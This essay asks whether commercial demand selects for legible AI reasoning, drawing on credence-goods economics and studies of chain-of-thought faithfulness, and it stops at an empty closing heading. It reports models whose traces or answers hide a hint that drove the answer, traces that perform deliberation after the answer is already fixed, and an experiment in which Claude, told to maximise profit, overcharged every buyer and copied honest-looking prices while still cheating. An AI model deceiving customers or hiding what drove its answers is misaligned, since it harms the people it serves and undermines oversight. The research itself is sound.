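# Whether commercial demand selects for legible AI reasoning or against it

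## What is legible reasoning, and how could a market select for it?

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies train them on vast amounts of text and sell access to them. Many newer ones, called reasoning models, write out their working at length before they answer. Reasoning is legible when a reader can follow it well enough to catch its mistakes. Customers' money and attention might push companies towards models with legible reasoning, push companies away from such models, or make no difference.

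Suppose a homeowner owes $200,000 on a mortgage at 6 percent, and a lender offers to replace it with a loan at 5 percent for a $6,000 fee. She expects to sell the house in two years and asks a model whether to accept. One answer gives the arithmetic. The lower rate saves about $2,000 a year, so she would need three years to earn back the fee, and she should decline because she expects to sell in two. Another answer tells her that a full percentage point is a rare opportunity, that refinancing is among the most dependable ways to strengthen a household's finances, and that now is an excellent time to act.

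She can check the arithmetic with a calculator, and if she has misremembered the fee, she can see which step changes. The sales pitch is wrong and gives her nothing to check, but it reads well. She may never discover the error, since few people go back and work out what they would have paid otherwise. Economists call a purchase like this a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Whether a market selects for legible reasoning depends on which of these two kinds of answer buyers choose.

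### What a reasoning model produces

A model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. It contains intermediate steps, false starts and corrections, and often runs to thousands of words. Many companies withhold the raw trace and show users a shorter reasoning summary instead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as doing this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compares traces across models but excludes those three companies' commercial models, because their APIs return only summaries.

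A model can also write an explanation to justify an answer that already exists. Palod and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write justifications for answers from a different model, DeepSeek R1. These justifications look like any other explanation, although V3 had no part in reaching the answers.

What a customer can check depends heavily on which of these texts she sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. The models gave the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases. In 55.4 percent of those cases, the trace contained words referring to the hint but the final answer did not; in another 11.8 percent, neither did. Someone reading only the answers would therefore have found no mention of the hint about two thirds of the time. Young searched for keywords,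 a crude test of whether a text acknowledges an influence, but the reverse pattern (hint in the answer, absent from the trace) appeared in only 0.5 percent of cases.

### Legibility and the things people confuse with it

Legibility is how well a given reader, with realistic time and skill, can follow a model's reasoning or output and find its errors. The usage goes back to the OpenAI paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which applies the word to reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" and formally defines checkability. In this definition, a prover writes a solution to a problem, and a verifier gives it a score between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept). Completeness requires that the prover's solutions are correct and that the verifier scores every one of them 1. Soundness requires that the verifier scores 0 for every wrong solution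 that any model of the same class could write, including a model trained to deceive it. No real model or person meets either condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often a verifier accepts correct solutions and rejects wrong ones.

Soundness is the most important part of this definition. A reader who accepts anything that looks tidy will pass the completeness test whenever the model is right, so whether the reader is checking anything can be tested only with wrong solutions.

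Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found readable traces that were unfaithful. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict which option the model would eventually choose, and compared them with a second model that read only the visible text. On general-knowledge questions that mostly need recall, the probes could often predict the final choice near the start, while the text still presented the question as open. The gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions. Their index of the mismatch, which is near zero when text and internal activity become informative at the same rate, was 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on the science questions for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from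 OpenAI, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions do not guarantee a faithful trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a case in which a readout of the model's internal state favoured one answer while the written derivation computed a different value. However, that readout may register only a leaning towards a particular word rather than knowledge of the solution.

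The homeowner can ignore faithfulness almost entirely, because if the arithmetic holds, it does not matter how the model arrived at it. Kirchner and colleagues likewise treat checking a solution as independent of how the prover reached it. Faithfulness matters much more to a buyer who wants to know whether a hidden hint or a commercial interest shaped the advice.

Reasoning can be legible but wrong, or correct but illegible. An answer that misstates the lender's fee can still be legible, which lets the homeowner catch the mistake. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) allows a confused trace to count as legible, provided a person can follow the confusion.

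A recent example of the opposite case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reckons that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct after several independent checking programs had accepted it, and looked forward to the work of explaining its ideas. Alpöge had tried to produce a version for human readers. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the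 Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that version passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Checking an answer takes a buyer time, money and skill. A mechanical checker can greatly reduce that burden without anyone reading the reasoning. Where such checkers exist, customers may pay a lot for verified work without caring whether its reasoning is legible.

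Length is also a poor proxy for legibility. Roytburg and colleagues point out that a trace containing only the words "the answer is 5" is as short as a trace can be but contains no reasoning. Adding words doesn't necessarily help either. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, ran experiments with 301 people and models that are now several generations old. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the models' answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy.

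That kind of length is one ingredient of persuasive fluency, meaning the features of an answer that raise belief in it whether or not it is correct. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a clear example. Twenty-eight people tried to predict how the model GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale and their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The group was small, and predicting a model's answers is different from checking them, but confidence rose far more than accuracy. Clear writing can serve both legibility and fluency, so the two can't be distinguished by looking at correct answers. The difference appears in wrong answers, where legible writing helps readers find an error that merely fluent writing would help hide.

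### Legible to whom?

The definition mentions a given reader because text that is clear to one reader can be opaque to another. A consumer has a few minutes and no special training. A software developer can run the code a model has written and read the parts that fail. An auditor has hours and a duty to ask where a figure came from. Increasingly, the reader is a weaker model that a company uses as a cheap way to check a stronger model's output.

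Measurements of legibility therefore depend on the reader the researchers had in mind. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume a reader with the same language skills as the user, so a trace written in Chinese in reply to an English question scores zero, even if a Chinese speaker would find it clear. An AI judge standing in for this reader gave each of five reasoning models a legibility score of at least 97 percent on traces that had led to correct answers to hard problems. GPT-OSS 120B scored 99.7 percent. The same model came 11th out of 12 when Roytburg and colleagues measured how well much weaker models could finish a problem after reading part of the trace. The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things for different readers, but a company could honestly advertise either one. A capable AI judge may also conclude that a person could follow a text when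 a person actually could not.

Sometimes a reader can't check reasoning because they lack the relevant facts, however clearly it is written. Roytburg and colleagues found that small models were worse at judging traces about graduate-level science than traces about mathematics or logic, and attributed this to missing facts that the checker cannot work out from the trace. Many people who buy medical or legal answers presumably lack the necessary facts too. However, Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model to satisfy small verifiers on school mathematics also made its correct solutions easier for time-pressed people to judge. This suggests that legibility to one kind of reader can carry over to another, at least on problems that both understand.

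### How selection could work

Market selection means that a trait spreads because models with it get more use, revenue or training reward than models without it. This can happen through three channels, and one may favor a trait that another selects against.

The most familiar way a market could select for legible reasoning is through buyers' choices, as customers try products, subscribe, switch and cancel. These choices favour legible models only if buyers can tell which models are legible, care enough to act on the difference, and have access to a legible product. An accounting firm that must answer for its figures might meet all three conditions. The homeowner might meet none of them, and if she finds the sales pitch more reassuring, her choice selects against legibility.

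The market can also select through product metrics and training on user approval, without anyone comparing two vendors. A company can record which of two replies a user prefers, who clicks a thumbs-up and who comes back the next day. It can then train its next model to produce whatever earned approval, often using a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score answers. Users decide whether to subscribe perhaps once a year and after some thought, while approval signals accumulate with every conversation and reflect a few seconds' impression. A slight preference for smooth answers could therefore shape a model long before it affected sales.

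Finally, costs and competition can determine whether a company offers legible reasoning, whatever buyers want. Generating text costs money, and competitors can use published traces for distillation, training their own models on them to copy abilities cheaply. Making work checkable may also reduce performance. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get answers right, it reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions became hard for people to evaluate. Their method for keeping solutions checkable gave up part of the accuracy gain, a loss they call a legibility tax. Cost pressure does not always make reasoning less legible, however. Boppana and colleagues could stop a model once their probe could predict its answer with high confidence, which saved up to 80 percent of the generated text on easy questions at similar accuracy. A company that did this to save money would mostly be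 removing theatrical deliberation, which the model writes after it has already reached its answer.

Because of this last channel, what companies supply is weak evidence of what customers demand. If every leading firm hides its traces, the reason could be that customers don't want them or that the firms fear copying.

### What would count as evidence

If the market selects for legible reasoning, then among models of similar accuracy, speed and price, those whose errors readers can find should win more customers, command higher prices or score better in training that rewards approval. If it selects against legibility, answers that are as convincing when wrong as when right should attract more customers or higher approval scores, and companies that make their work easier to check should suffer losses. If the market is indifferent, sales should depend on accuracy, speed and price, and customers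 should not respond when companies make reasoning more or less readable.

Nearly all the available data have two problems. Readable models may sell because they are better or cheaper in other ways, so a comparison that does not hold quality fixed is weak evidence that buyers want legibility. Buyers also cannot respond to a difference they cannot see, so it is hard to tell whether they are indifferent to legibility or unaware of it.

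Stated preferences are the weakest kind of evidence. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people a model's reasoning in six layouts, with an error planted in some of the traces. A layout that states a plan and then carries it out won the most votes for overall preference, 26 percent, against 22 percent for plain step-by-step reasoning. Yet participants located the planted error 57.1 percent of the time with the plan and 95.5 percent with the plain steps, and they raised false alarms on 19.2 percent of sound traces with the plan and 7.7 percent with the plain steps. The gap in votes amounts to two people, so participants hardly rejected the plain layout, but their votes did not reflect the large difference in how well the two layouts worked.

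Incentivised choice is better, because participants lose something when they make mistakes. Palod and colleagues paid people $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment on eight answers, half of which were wrong. The bonus gave participants a reason to read carefully, but the researchers assigned the type of explanation, so the study measured judgment under incentives, not demand. A fuller test would let people choose between seeing the arithmetic and reading a sales pitch, then have them bear the loss if the advice was bad.

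Usage data record what large numbers of people do for their own purposes, but defaults, habit and free access make it harder to infer demand from them. Payment ranks highest as evidence of demand because the buyer gives something up. But a subscription bundles reasoning with speed, accuracy and brand, and the person who pays is often an employer who never reads the output. The most informative payment data would be the price difference between versions of the same model with and without checkable work, or the number of customers who left after a company hid its traces. The ranking also assumes studies of comparable quality, and a careful experiment with small stakes can be better evidence than a revenue figure with a dozen possible causes. Payment also doesn't show whether the buyer benefits, since the homeowner may gladly pay for the pitch that costs her $2,000.

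## What does the economics of credence goods predict?

The homeowner who asks a model about her mortgage is in much the same position as someone who leaves a car with an unfamiliar mechanic. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are a search good because a buyer can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good because she has to drink it to judge it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third category, credence goods, which includes repairs and medical treatment.

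*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two ways economists use the term "credence good." In the first, the buyer sees the outcome but doesn't know what she needed. Her repaired car runs, for example, but the old part might have lasted for years. In the second, she knows what she wants but can't tell whether she got it, as with organic food. AI answers come in both kinds. A developer whose program now works may have paid for far more computing than the job required, while a homeowner who wants correct advice can't tell whether she received it.

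### Three ways to cheat and two remedies

Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer set out the standard framework in 2006. A customer has either a minor problem or a serious one and doesn't know which. The expert diagnoses the problem, then provides either a cheap service that fixes only minor problems or an expensive one that fixes both. The expert can undertreat by providing the cheap service for a serious problem, overtreat by providing the expensive service for a minor one, or overcharge by providing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one.

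An AI company undertreats if it gives a hard question too little work, for instance by sending it to a small model or cutting the reasoning short. It overtreats if it runs a long computation on a question that needed one line of arithmetic. It overcharges if it bills for work it didn't do, and customers who pay by the word for reasoning they can't see would have trouble noticing.

The framework includes two remedies. Under verifiability, the customer can observe which service she received, so the seller has to bill for that one. Under liability, the seller has to solve the customer's problem. For an AI answer, verifiability would mean seeing which model ran and how much work it did. Liability would mean that the company bears the loss from a wrong answer.

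In the 2011 study, the two problems are equally likely, and a solution is worth 10 to the customer. The cheap service costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. If the customer and seller don't trade, each gets 1.6. The seller posts a whole-number price for each service before the customer decides whether to trade.

Without either remedy, a selfish seller always does the cheap job and bills for the expensive one. A customer who foresees this expects a benefit of 5, because the cheap job works half the time, and will pay at most 3. But a price of 3 gives the seller a profit of 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out of the market, so nobody trades.

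Verifiability should fix this through prices. Suppose the seller charges 6 for the cheap service and 10 for the expensive one. She earns 4 either way, so she has no reason to cheat, and the customer pays 8 on average and gains 2. If she charged 6 and 8 instead, she would earn 4 on the cheap service and only 2 on the expensive one, so she would be tempted to provide the cheap service even when the customer needed the expensive one. A shrewd customer would anticipate this and stay away, so sellers should end up posting prices with equal markups.

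Under liability, the seller has to fix whatever is wrong, and she bills for the expensive service every time. Customers expect that, pay 8, and again come out 2 ahead. They overpay for minor problems, but every problem gets solved. In theory, the two remedies are equally good.

Verifiability in this sense is weaker than legibility. A mechanic who leaves the old parts in the car's boot proves that he replaced them, but the owner still doesn't know whether they were broken. Similarly, a customer given a raw reasoning trace of several thousand words can often tell only that the model produced a lot of text, not whether the work was any good. If she can follow the reasoning well enough to find the error, the answer is no longer a credence good for her.

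### The laboratory test

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 undergraduates, who earned 14 euros on average. They ran 16 versions of the market, one for each combination of having or not having liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. Participants played 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four buyers. With competition, buyers could compare all four sellers' prices and choose a seller. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but couldn't see how other buyers had fared.

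The table's first three columns of figures come from markets without competition or reputation. Undertreatment is the share of serious problems that got the cheap service. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that players achieved.

| Rule on sellers | Trade | Undertreatment | Efficiency | Efficiency with competition and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 18% | 14% |
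| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 84% | 96% |
| Both | 82% | impossible | 81% | 93% |

Liability had roughly the effect the theory predicted, but verifiability on its own had none. The 2006 survey had suggested having mechanics put the replaced parts in the customer's boot, but the 2011 study concludes that this is practically no help.

One reason is that sellers almost never posted prices with equal markups, which would have removed the incentive to cheat. Such prices made up about 4 percent of offers under verifiability, and in about 95 percent the cheap job was more profitable. The most common pair of prices was 6 and 8, which would split the gains evenly if every seller were honest. Buyers would have earned 1.6 a round by refusing these offers, but they accepted about half the time and earned 1.06. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer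 and Sutter, 2009), the working-paper version of the study, attributes this to overly optimistic expectations.

When markups were equal, sellers still overtreated in about 40 percent of cases. The researchers think this is because people care how they are doing relative to the other player. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller who honestly fixes a minor problem earns 2 while the buyer gets 6. If she does the expensive job instead, she still earns 2, but the buyer gets only 2 as well. Some sellers apparently preferred the equal outcome. An AI company is unlikely to share this motive, so part of the reason verifiability failed may not apply to AI. Buyers' failure to infer the seller's incentives from her prices seems more likely to apply.

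The last column is probably the most relevant to AI, where several well-known companies compete for customers who come back. Verifiability looks more useful there, with efficiency at 46 percent, against 14 percent under no rule, though efficiency under liability is still about twice as high as under verifiability. With no rule, competition and reputation raised trade from 45 to 85 percent of rounds but did not improve efficiency. Buyers traded more because prices had fallen, and 64 percent of the time they chose the seller with the lowest price for the expensive service. Competition therefore selected sellers mostly on price, which buyers could see, and the undertreatment rate was 64 percent.

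Selfishness was far from universal. With no rule and no competition, 27 percent of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds.

### Where an AI answer differs

The mechanic in this model saves money by doing the cheap job, but a short text answer costs a company almost nothing whether it is right or wrong, so the company has little to gain from giving a bad one on purpose. Most wrong answers presumably come from models that couldn't do better. Sellers in the experiment always knew what the buyer needed and could always supply it, so a liability rule could eliminate bad service. A company whose model makes unintended mistakes can't comply by always supplying a correct answer. If it accepts liability, it is selling insurance along with the answer and has to charge enough to cover the claims.

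Companies are again tempted to skimp with reasoning models, because long traces cost money to generate. Flat subscriptions increase the temptation, since the company earns the same from an answer however much computing it uses. Charging the same price for both services in the experiment is a rough equivalent. Dulleck and colleagues report in the working paper that, under verifiability, sellers who charged 8 for either service undertreated every buyer with a serious problem. Undertreatment fell to zero as the price of the cheap service fell towards 4.

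People also use AI models far more often than they visit a mechanic, and they can test some of the answers. They can run the code, and the homeowner can check the arithmetic with a calculator. For questions like these, an AI answer is an experience good, or even a search good if the customer tests it before relying on it. The same model also answers questions that the customer can't test. A company might therefore earn a deserved reputation on the testable questions and carry it over to the rest, provided that models that answer the first kind well also answer the second kind well.

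The buyer can also get a second opinion in seconds by putting the same question to a rival model. The second opinion may help less if both models make the same mistake.

### What repair shops do with a half-informed customer

Many readers will follow only part of a model's reasoning, but partial knowledge might still protect them if experts behave better towards customers who seem informed. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023) tested this in German computer-repair shops.

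The researchers bought 12 refurbished laptops and pushed the memory modules slightly out of their slots, so that each machine beeped and wouldn't start. The proper repair is to push the modules back in. When they later surveyed 30 shops, 28 called the fault easy or very easy to diagnose. Web pages that explain the beeps list a memory fault first and a main-board fault second, so a customer who looks them up gets a clue but can't be sure of the cause.

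The researchers took the laptops to 119 shops. The average bill was €38.21 when the customer's email included no diagnosis. It was €44.85 when the customer correctly suggested a memory problem, a difference that could easily be chance. When the customer wrongly suggested the main board, the average was €84.50, or €67.10 without one shop that charged €450. The average bill was also higher when the customer set a higher price limit, at €86.86 with a limit of €200 and €47.09 with a limit of €50. When customers gave a wrong diagnosis or the high limit, 22 percent of shops claimed to have done work that the laptop didn't need, compared with 7 percent in all other cases.

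Mentioning a correct guess didn't help customers, and mentioning a wrong one was expensive. Since a customer can't tell whether her guess is right, Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that mentioning it is a costly mistake on average. Someone who tells a model her own theory before asking for its view may run a related risk, although a model that goes along with her isn't overcharging her. The experiment didn't test whether partial knowledge helps with checking, because the customers announced their guesses in advance and never used them to question the result.

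The second half of the study, in Berlin, is more encouraging. The researchers presented the same fault to 58 shops with online reviews. Shops rated above the median charged €43.48 on average, while those below it charged €59.52, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Reviewers mostly wrote about friendliness and whether the repair had worked, and seldom about price. Shops that did better on qualities customers could see also seem to have been more honest, even though customers couldn't observe that honesty.

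If AI models are like this, buyers could find the reliable ones without reading any reasoning, and legibility would matter less to them. But the pattern depended on trustworthy reviews. Among reviews that the review site Yelp considers less reliable and doesn't recommend, more praise went with higher prices. AI companies can also improve the visible qualities directly, by training a model to sound friendly and confident, so the link between visible and hidden qualities may be weaker than it is for repair shops.

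### When the expert is an AI

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, added AI sellers to the laboratory game. Human buyers chose among four sellers in a single round played for real money. The AI seller was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to maximise the profit of the person it played for.

With no rule in place, 66 percent of buyers traded when the sellers were human and between 44 and 50 percent when they were AI. Buyers were sensible to be more cautious with AI sellers, because roughly 30 percent of human sellers intended to cheat at least one of their four potential customers, whereas Claude did the cheap job for every customer and billed for the expensive one. Under liability, 77 or 78 percent of buyers traded whether the seller was human or AI.

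In a variation that bears on persuasive fluency, Erlei gave Claude 300 records of human buyers choosing among human sellers. Under verifiability, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, whose equal markups signal an honest seller. In response, 67 percent of buyers traded, about as many as with human sellers. Claude still did the cheap job every time, although it gained nothing by doing so at those prices. It had learned from the human examples to post prices that looked honest, without learning the honest behaviour that usually goes with them.

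A further experiment with 610 people compared transparency with obfuscation. Human sellers could let Claude make their decisions, and in some versions they also chose its objective. They could tell it to maximise their own profit, to maximise the combined payoff of seller and buyer, or to take fairness between the two into account, or they could leave the objective blank. Some buyers saw the objective and others didn't.

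When sellers chose the model's objective and no rule applied, the market did select for the better product once buyers could recognise it. While the objective was hidden, 53 percent of buyers went to a profit-maximising model, which tended to post the lowest prices. When buyers could see the objective, only 11 percent did, and the share choosing a model that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. Total trade rose from 66 to 80 percent, and buyers' average earnings rose from 1.7 to 2.9.

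The buyers had an unusually easy task, though, because they read a one-line statement of the model's objective that the experimenter guaranteed was true. A reasoning trace is much longer and may be unfaithful. With no rule, sellers earned most, 1.9 on average, when every AI pursued its owner's profit and buyers couldn't see this. They earned 1.5 when they chose the objective and buyers saw it. Sellers as a group would therefore rather hide the objective, although a single honest seller might still gain by disclosing it. Under liability, disclosure made no significant difference to efficiency.

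Customers' own AI agents may shop and check for them, so customers may not need to read anything themselves. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers. In a single round with no rule, the AI buyers stayed away unless sellers were instructed to maximise the combined payoff. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers were trading by the fourth, but sellers pursuing their own profit kept undertreating almost everyone.

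The AI buyers had answered comprehension questions about the game correctly, but they chose by price and ignored what the markups implied about the seller's incentives. They also didn't use sellers' records consistently. With profit-seeking sellers and no rule in place, four buyers together earned $160 over the game when they couldn't tell sellers apart and only $55 when they could. They would have earned about $102 by never trading. With sellers who had no stated objective, being able to tell sellers apart raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. The effects of verifiability were just as inconsistent, and in one comparison efficiency was 47 percent without it and 9 percent with it.

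In these markets, a seller with any customers usually had about three of the four buyers, compared with about one and a half for the human sellers of 2011. So AI buyers may concentrate demand more than people do while still selecting for the wrong thing. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and a newer model, or one explicitly instructed to check its purchases, might do better.

### When is a check worth its cost?

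The credence-goods framework takes the buyer's ignorance as given. Legible reasoning lets her reduce it with some time and effort. The small model below uses hypothetical numbers to illustrate what that is worth.

Suppose an answer is wrong with probability p, and a user who acts on a wrong answer loses L. A check costs her c and catches an error with probability d. Checking reduces her average loss from errors from pL to (1 − d)pL, so it is worthwhile only if dpL is greater than c.

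Let L be $200 and d be 0.8, and suppose that 5 percent of answers are wrong. A check then prevents an average loss of $8. If it costs $15 of her time, she won't bother, and she loses an average of $10 per answer. If clearer reasoning cuts the cost to $3, she checks, and her average total falls to $5: $3 for the check and $2 for missed errors. She should therefore pay at most $5 extra per answer for the clearer version.

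| Share of answers that are wrong | Average saving from a check, before its cost | Value of cutting the cost from $15 to $3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.60 | $0 |
| 2% | $3.20 | $0.20 |
| 5% | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| 10% | $16.00 | $12.00 |

Legibility can also raise d, the chance of catching an error. With a $3 check and a 5 percent error rate, the 38-point gap between plain steps and a stated plan in Lim, Shin and Hong's experiment would be worth about $3.80 per answer, ignoring the cost of false alarms.

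In the top row of the table, where only 1 percent of answers are wrong, errors cost the user an average of $2 per answer. Even a $3 check would cost more than it saves, so she will pay nothing for clearer reasoning. Demand for legible reasoning can therefore fall as models become more accurate.

The size of this effect depends on the stakes. If people trust better models with bigger decisions, L rises as p falls. At a 1 percent error rate and a loss of $1,000, a check again saves $8 on average, and the clearer version is again worth $5. Bigger tasks probably also take longer to check, which would make an easily checked version even more valuable, as long as it is still worth checking.

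If the company covers the homeowner's loss, L is zero for her and she has no financial reason to read the reasoning. The company bears the loss instead, so it has a strong reason to want cheap checks. This fits the 2011 result that verifiability added nothing once liability was in force. Dulleck and colleagues note that strict liability is hard to impose when a court can't establish whether the service worked, so the homeowner might still need legible reasoning to make a claim.

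So far we have assumed that the user knows the true error rate, but in practice she acts on the rate she believes. Suppose 5 percent of answers are wrong but she thinks it is 1 percent. She won't check even when checking costs only $3, so she loses $10 per answer instead of $5. She also sees no reason to pay for legibility. Fluent, persuasive answers make her think errors are rarer, as longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A company can therefore weaken demand for checkable answers by making its model more reliable or just by making it sound more reliable, and its customers may not be able to tell which it has done.

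Experience corrects such beliefs only if errors come to light. If a user never checks and only one error in five eventually comes to light, a model that is wrong 5 percent of the time will look wrong 1 percent of the time. She has no reason to start checking, and without checking she won't learn the true rate. The buyers in the 2011 experiment behaved somewhat like this. In the markets without liability or competition, 57 percent of buyers traded again in the round after receiving adequate service, compared with 32 percent after being undertreated. Buyers with minor problems could not be undertreated, so a run of good rounds was weaker evidence about the seller than they seem to have assumed.

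## Does competition push sellers to reveal their reasoning?

A user who never checks an AI's answers can't learn how often they are wrong. The company that sells them may have a good idea of its error rate, and if the rate is low, it has a reason to tell her. Two papers from 1981 used this idea to argue that sellers will reveal nearly everything they know about their products, even if no law requires it. Economists call this the unravelling argument, and it is the strongest case for expecting a market to favour visible reasoning.

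### Why silence should look bad

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer can't see inside. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and got a better price. If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst case that a vague statement allows, so the seller may as well give the exact number.

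The same logic keeps any group of sellers from staying silent together. Suppose good and mediocre sellers all stay silent and buyers pay each of them for average quality. The best seller gets less than her product is worth, so she discloses. That lowers the average for the rest, so the next best seller wants to disclose, and so on down to the worst. The argument relies on buyers' suspicion and doesn't require rivalry between sellers. Grossman proves the result for a monopolist and treats the case of many competing sellers as fairly obvious.

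Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

By this argument, an AI company whose model reasons soundly would show its reasoning traces. Customers would assume the worst of any rival that didn't and leave it, until only the company with the worst reasoning had anything to gain from hiding it.

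### Do the premises hold for AI models?

Grossman assumes that sellers tell the truth, either because the law forbids lying or because they guarantee what they say. This works for a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can confirm. It works less well for a reasoning trace, because traces can be unfaithful. A company can publish exactly what its model wrote and still reveal little about how the model reached its answer. A reasoning summary is worse, because the customer has no original to compare it with. The assumption does hold for a derivation that can be checked on its own, such as the homeowner's arithmetic.

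Sellers must also be able to disclose information, and buyers to check it, with almost no effort or expense. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who has contributed to the study of ulcers, but whose contribution might take four years of medical training to explain. The doctor could instead claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient couldn't verify it. Someone who receives several thousand words of reasoning about a drug interaction is in much the same position as the patient, while a developer who can run the code is closer to the diamond buyer.

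Buyers must also be able to tell when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom notes that his main result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a customer may not know whether a company has ever measured its error rate on mortgage questions, so a company with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never measured. Hidden traces are easier to notice, because anyone who knows that reasoning models write a trace knows that the company has one.

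Finally, buyers have to suspect that a seller who withholds its reasoning has something to hide, and the evidence is discouraging. Buyers in the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues often accepted prices that openly gave the seller a reason to cheat. Chatbot users seem unlikely to be more suspicious when the only warning sign is missing reasoning.

Even if all these premises held, unravelling would predict only that companies reveal their quality, which they can do without showing the AI's reasoning, for example by publishing test scores or offering a free trial. Grossman's alternative is a warranty. A lawyer who can't explain every past case to a client can say "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." Buyers offered less than full cover should again suspect low quality, so in this model even a monopolist offers full cover. An AI company that offered full cover would be accepting liability,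 and its customers would have little need to read the AI's reasoning.

Warranties need an outcome that both sides can observe, so they work poorly for advice whose errors rarely come to light. Grossman's basic model also assumes that the buyer can't affect the outcome. But a homeowner can make the AI's answer wrong by giving it the wrong fee, so a company would be wary of guaranteeing the answer.

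### When showing the work is expensive

Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect an answer to be worth. Disclosure costs the seller k, so a seller of quality q who discloses earns q − k. If sellers below some cutoff t stay silent, buyers pay them their average quality, t/2. A seller at the cutoff earns the same either way, so t − k = t/2, which gives t = 2k.

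| Cost of disclosure, k | Who discloses | Price a silent seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone but the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | Quality above 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | Quality above 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody | 0.50 |

A small disclosure cost has little effect. At k = 0.1, four fifths of sellers still disclose, and buyers can still take silence as a sign of low quality. Once k reaches 0.5, even the highest-quality seller earns no more by disclosing than by staying silent, so buyers learn nothing about quality.

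But the cost of disclosure probably differs between companies. Competitors can use published traces for distillation, and they gain most by copying the best model. Suppose disclosure still costs 0.1 for most sellers but costs the top tenth 1, the full value of a perfect answer. The top sellers then have nothing to gain from disclosing, so they stay silent. They raise the average quality of the silent group, so a silent seller now earns 0.36 instead of 0.10, and more sellers of middling quality choose silence too. Only sellers with quality between 0.46 and 0.9 disclose. About 18 percent of the silent sellers come from the best tenth, and a customer who takes silence as a sign of poor quality would badly misjudge them.

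This result holds only if the loss from disclosure rises steeply near the top of the quality range. If every seller lost 30 percent of its quality by disclosing, for instance, all of them would disclose. The top sellers who stay silent also have a strong reason to find another way to stand out, because they are paid 0.36 for answers worth 0.95 on average. Test scores would let them demonstrate quality without giving away their reasoning. So buyers could learn a lot about which models are good while the best companies keep their traces private. Such a market would select for accuracy, and we would learn little from it about demand for legibility.

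Adding sellers doesn't necessarily help buyers when disclosure is costly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several informed parties who try to influence the same listener. Roughly, each party expects the others' information to bring the listener closer to its own view anyway, so it has less reason to disclose. Under some conditions, the listener is worse off with more informed parties.

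### Buyers who don't notice what is missing

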